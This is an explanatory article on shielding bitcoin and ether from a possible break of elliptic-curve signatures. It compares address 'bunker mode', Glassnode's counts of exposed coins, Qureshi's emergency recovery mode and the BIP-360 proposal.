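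This works only with some types of address. *BIP 360*, a draft change to Bitcoin, lists them (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024). Addresses beginning with 1, 3 or bc1q hide the public key until the owner spends from them. Taproot addresses, which begin with bc1p, contain the public key, so it is exposed even if the owner has never spent from the address. Public keys are also exposed for coins in Bitcoin's oldest format, including Satoshi Nakamoto's, and for those in an early format for payments that need several signatures.

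Careful bitcoin holders already avoid reusing addresses. Wise pointed out that in 2008 Nakamoto recommended a new key pair for every transaction, for privacy, and the pseudonymous reporter Juan Galt joked that "only an Ethereum developer" would call this bunker mode. Following this advice takes more work on Ethereum. An Ethereum address is also a hash of a public key, but Torpey explains that Ethereum users usually keep one account and pay from it repeatedly. Each payment leaves the rest of the balance in the same account, whose public key is now exposed. The owner has to send the remainder to a new account separately, ideally in the same block, and move any other tokens too.

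The public key is also visible while a payment waits to join the blockchain, which on Bitcoin takes about ten minutes or longer. An attacker who needed a week to recover a private key, as in Drake's example, would finish long after the coins had moved. The attack would have to run about a thousand times faster to steal the coins during that wait. Holders might not know if an attack had become that fast.

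Drake acknowledged the difficulty in his original post, which Wise quotes: "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography." Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum yet has post-AI signatures for ordinary payments. Bunker mode therefore means waiting for them, and it suits savings better than money in daily use.

### How many bitcoins have exposed keys

The data company Glassnode estimated that about 31% of all bitcoins have exposed public keys. Its co-founder Rafael Schultze-Kraft counted about 6.26 million such coins, according to a report in The Defiant that Stone cites. The share was 24.8% in early 2021.

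Bitcoin traded at $44,392 early in the afternoon of 5 December, New York time, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026). At that price the 6.26 million coins were worth about $278 billion, down from about $513 billion on 8 October, the day after Drake's warning, when the price was about $82,000. A thief couldn't have sold them for close to either amount.

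Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* gave a slightly lower count in May, and *Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026) gave a higher one from 10 November.

| Glassnode count | Exposed bitcoins | Share of supply | Exposed through reuse | Exposed by address type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 6.04 million | 30.2% | 4.12 million | 1.92 million |
| Cited by Stone, 24 October | 6.26 million | About 31% | 4.33 million | 1.94 million |
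| 10 November | 7.12 million | 35.4% | About 5.19 million | About 1.93 million |

Exposure due to address type hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from owners reusing addresses. Exchanges accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Their reused addresses held about 8% of all bitcoins in May and 11.6% in November, a month after Drake urged large holders to move to fresh addresses.

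Drake had named Binance, Robinhood and Tether as examples of who should go first, and Glassnode's May figures suggest that these were good choices. Glassnode found visible keys behind 85% of the bitcoins it could attribute to Binance, and behind all of those at Robinhood and at Bitfinex, Tether's sister company. The share was 5% at Coinbase and zero for the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and El Salvador. Glassnode warned against treating these numbers as a security ranking. But Coinbase's figure suggests that even a large exchange can avoid most of this exposure, and a few companies could remove much of the total without any change to Bitcoin.

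The coins exposed by address type are harder to protect. About 1.71 million of them are very old, and many of their owners may have died or lost their keys.

### Four objections to the bunker

Glassnode can count only the keys that appear on the blockchain. Zach Herbert, co-founder of the hardware-wallet maker Foundation, pointed out that wallet apps may already hold the others. Most wallets derive all their addresses from a single secret. They can produce an extended public key, from which an app can work out the wallet's public keys, including those for addresses the owner hasn't used yet. The app needs the extended key to display the balance and can't use it to spend coins. But if the app's maker keeps a copy on a server, anyone who breaks into the server gets the public keys that the owner was trying to hide.

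Beast and colleagues give the same warning about extended public keys. Moving coins to a new address in the same wallet wouldn't help, because the extended key usually covers that address too. The owner would need a new wallet whose extended key had never left the device. A thief would have to obtain a company's database to use extended keys, whereas anyone can download the blockchain. Herbert's objection makes bunker mode less reliable, but most thieves would probably still start with the keys visible on the blockchain.

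Eli Ben-Sasson, co-founder of the blockchain company StarkWare, objected that other parts of Ethereum would fail even if people hid the keys to their own accounts. Validators, for example, can't hide their public keys, because other computers need them to check the votes on each new block. Anyone who forged enough votes could disrupt the record of who owns what, including the coins in bunkers. Many people also keep money in smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that hold and lend out coins. The holder of a contract's administrative key can sometimes change or empty the contract. An ordinary user can't fix either problem by moving to a new address.

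Ben-Sasson's company builds proofs from hash functions, so it could profit from a move away from elliptic curves. But the validators' curve is one of these shared parts of the network, and Vitalik Buterin's warning about it in December made the objection look stronger than it had in October.

Taylor Monahan, a security researcher known for investigating cryptocurrency thefts, expected a break to cause a wider collapse that would make even the saved coins worthless, and Qureshi argued the same. The very old bitcoins support this view. Even if every exchange and active holder moved their coins in time, a thief could still take those 1.71 million coins, worth about $76 billion at the 5 December price, and start selling them.

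Wise reports that Drake thought these same coins would help protect smaller holders, because thieves would go after Nakamoto's exposed wallets before hidden ones. Drake and Monahan could both be right. The theft of Nakamoto's coins would give other people time to react, but every buyer would also learn that a valid signature no longer proved ownership. If developers had new signatures ready, the price might recover, and holders who still had their coins would then be far better off than those who had lost them. Monahan's argument is strongest if no replacement for the current signatures is near.

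Buterin was more worried about ordinary mistakes, having lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. A holder can lose the recovery phrase for a new wallet, send coins to the wrong address or install a fake app. If millions of people migrated, some would certainly make these mistakes, while the cryptography might never be broken. Drake's plan partly addresses this risk by starting with large companies, whose staff can test a move with a small sum first. It helps individuals less, since they would have to change addresses again after every payment.

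### Qureshi's recovery mode

Qureshi wanted a backup that would protect a whole blockchain at once. In his October essay he called it "cryptographic recovery mode".

At its next upgrade, a blockchain would add a very simple signature system built on hash functions, and each user would create a backup key in it and link that key to their ordinary address. This would be optional for the first few months. After that, the network would reject any ECDSA payment from an address without a backup key, and exchanges and wallet apps would prompt their customers to create one. People would still use ECDSA for everyday payments because the backup would be slow and expensive.

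If someone then broke ECDSA, the validators could vote to throw an emergency switch without waiting for another upgrade. Ordinary ECDSA payments would stop, and people would spend with their backup keys instead. Qureshi expects the network to become extremely slow and most lending and trading services to stop working. But balances would be safe while developers worked out which cryptography was still sound and how to restore normal speed.

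Users would have to link backup keys to their addresses before ECDSA was broken, because once anyone could forge its signatures, a thief could link a new backup key to an address as easily as its owner could. This is a good reason to make the backups compulsory early. Some people would still miss the deadline, and Qureshi has a separate plan for them.

Holders who still had their recovery phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys, could use a proof based on hash functions to show that they knew the phrase without revealing it. Buterin suggested something similar in 2024. Qureshi thinks this would be simple for addresses that had never signed a payment, so people in bunker mode should be able to use it easily.

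Owners who couldn't produce such a proof would have to give an ECDSA signature and also solve a computing puzzle. The puzzle would be 100 times as hard for an account with 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, as for an account with one, and its difficulty would double every day. The true owner could start at once, while a thief would have to recover the private key first. If that took a week, the thief's puzzle would be 128 times as hard as on the first day. If validators saw mass theft, they could raise the difficulty faster, or make the puzzle impossible, which would permanently freeze the remaining coins.

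The race would favour owners less than Qureshi suggests. A thief with a large cluster of processors might solve puzzles many thousands of times faster than an owner with a laptop. A thief who had spent months secretly recovering keys before the switch would face no delay.

Qureshi also wants blockchains to make decisions faster in a crisis, even if that means looser rules and more power for validators. But people value blockchains partly because no small group can freeze their money, and under his plan a false alarm could nearly halt a working network.

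On Ethereum, an attacker who could break elliptic-curve cryptography might be able to forge the validators' vote on the emergency switch, so the network would have to replace the validators' signature scheme first. Qureshi says he is neither a cryptographer nor a protocol designer and has surely missed important details.

### BIP-360 and the January drafts

Bitcoin developers discuss changes through numbered documents called Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. BIP-360 received its number in December 2024 and is still a draft.

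The owner of a Taproot coin can spend it either by signing with the key contained in the address or by meeting one of a set of conditions written in advance, such as signatures from two of three business partners. BIP-360 would create a new type of address, beginning with bc1z, that drops the key and contains only a hash representing the whole set of conditions. To spend the coin, the owner would reveal one condition and satisfy it.

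BIP-360 would protect stationary coins from quantum computers and from classical attacks on elliptic curves, but it has the same limits as bunker mode. Spending with today's signatures reveals a key, reusing the address leaves any remaining coins exposed, and a fast enough attacker could still steal the coins while a payment awaits confirmation. Owners of existing Taproot coins would also have to move them to the new addresses. BIP-360 would add little by itself for coins at an unused bc1q address.

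The proposed address type matters more as preparation for new signatures. It would support the part of Bitcoin's software where developers could most easily add post-quantum signature checks, which older addresses that hide the key don't support. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Advances Toward Quantum Resistance*, Hunter Beast calls the proposal "a first step" towards a larger set of changes. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are candidates for the new signatures.

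The first step would take up little extra space. To authorise spending a coin, the owner would publish at least 135 bytes of data, compared with 66 for the simplest Taproot payment. SLH-DSA signatures are so much larger that each block would have room for far fewer payments, unless developers found a smaller alternative or made the blocks larger.

The US agencies' warning of 2 December gave Bitcoin's developers more reason to hurry. The next day, nine of them announced in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. They intended to draft a set of proposals by the end of January 2027, including a signature scheme, a way to use it in Bitcoin's spending conditions and at least one new type of output, the form in which the blockchain holds coins. They said they knew of no concrete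 attack and had no private information.

The nine developers didn't say whether the new type would be the one in BIP-360, and none of BIP-360's authors signed the statement. EconoTimes reported that the proposals would use hash-based signatures, but the statement leaves that choice open. EconoTimes also reported that nobody had given a date for activation. The developers wrote that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users. If it took three years, as Bitcoin's last upgrade did, the new signatures would arrive around the beginning of 2030.

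### Protection, cost and agreement

| Option | What it would protect | Main costs | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker mode | Coins that stay still and whose public keys nobody else has | Mistakes during the move, and a fresh address after every payment | Only the holder |
| Qureshi's recovery mode | Balances linked to a backup key, and some of the others | A compulsory extra key for every active user, and a very slow network in an emergency | Developers, validators and users to install it; validators to switch it on |
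| BIP-360 alone | Coins that stay still at the new addresses | Moving coins, and slightly larger payments | Bitcoin's developers, miners and users |
| BIP-360 with post-quantum signatures | Coins at the new addresses, including while the owner is spending them | Moving coins, and probably much larger payments | The same groups, who must also choose a signature scheme |

Drake's plan and Qureshi's are more compatible than they seemed in the October argument. Bunker mode could protect savings during the years it takes to change a blockchain, and it relies on the addresses that Qureshi's recovery proof could rescue most easily. Neither plan would do much for Bitcoin in Drake's worst case, where a break comes within months and attackers soon make it faster, because holders would have no safe way to spend their coins.

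Bitcoin's users would also have to decide what to do about coins whose owners cannot or will not move them. They could leave these coins for whoever recovers the keys first, or freeze them, which would take property from any owner who was merely inactive. Glassnode expects any such change to be contentious. Beast has said that the BIP-360 team is exploring proposals for these coins. Until users agree on one, even people who have moved their own bitcoins safely could see them lose most of their value in the kind of collapse Monahan described.
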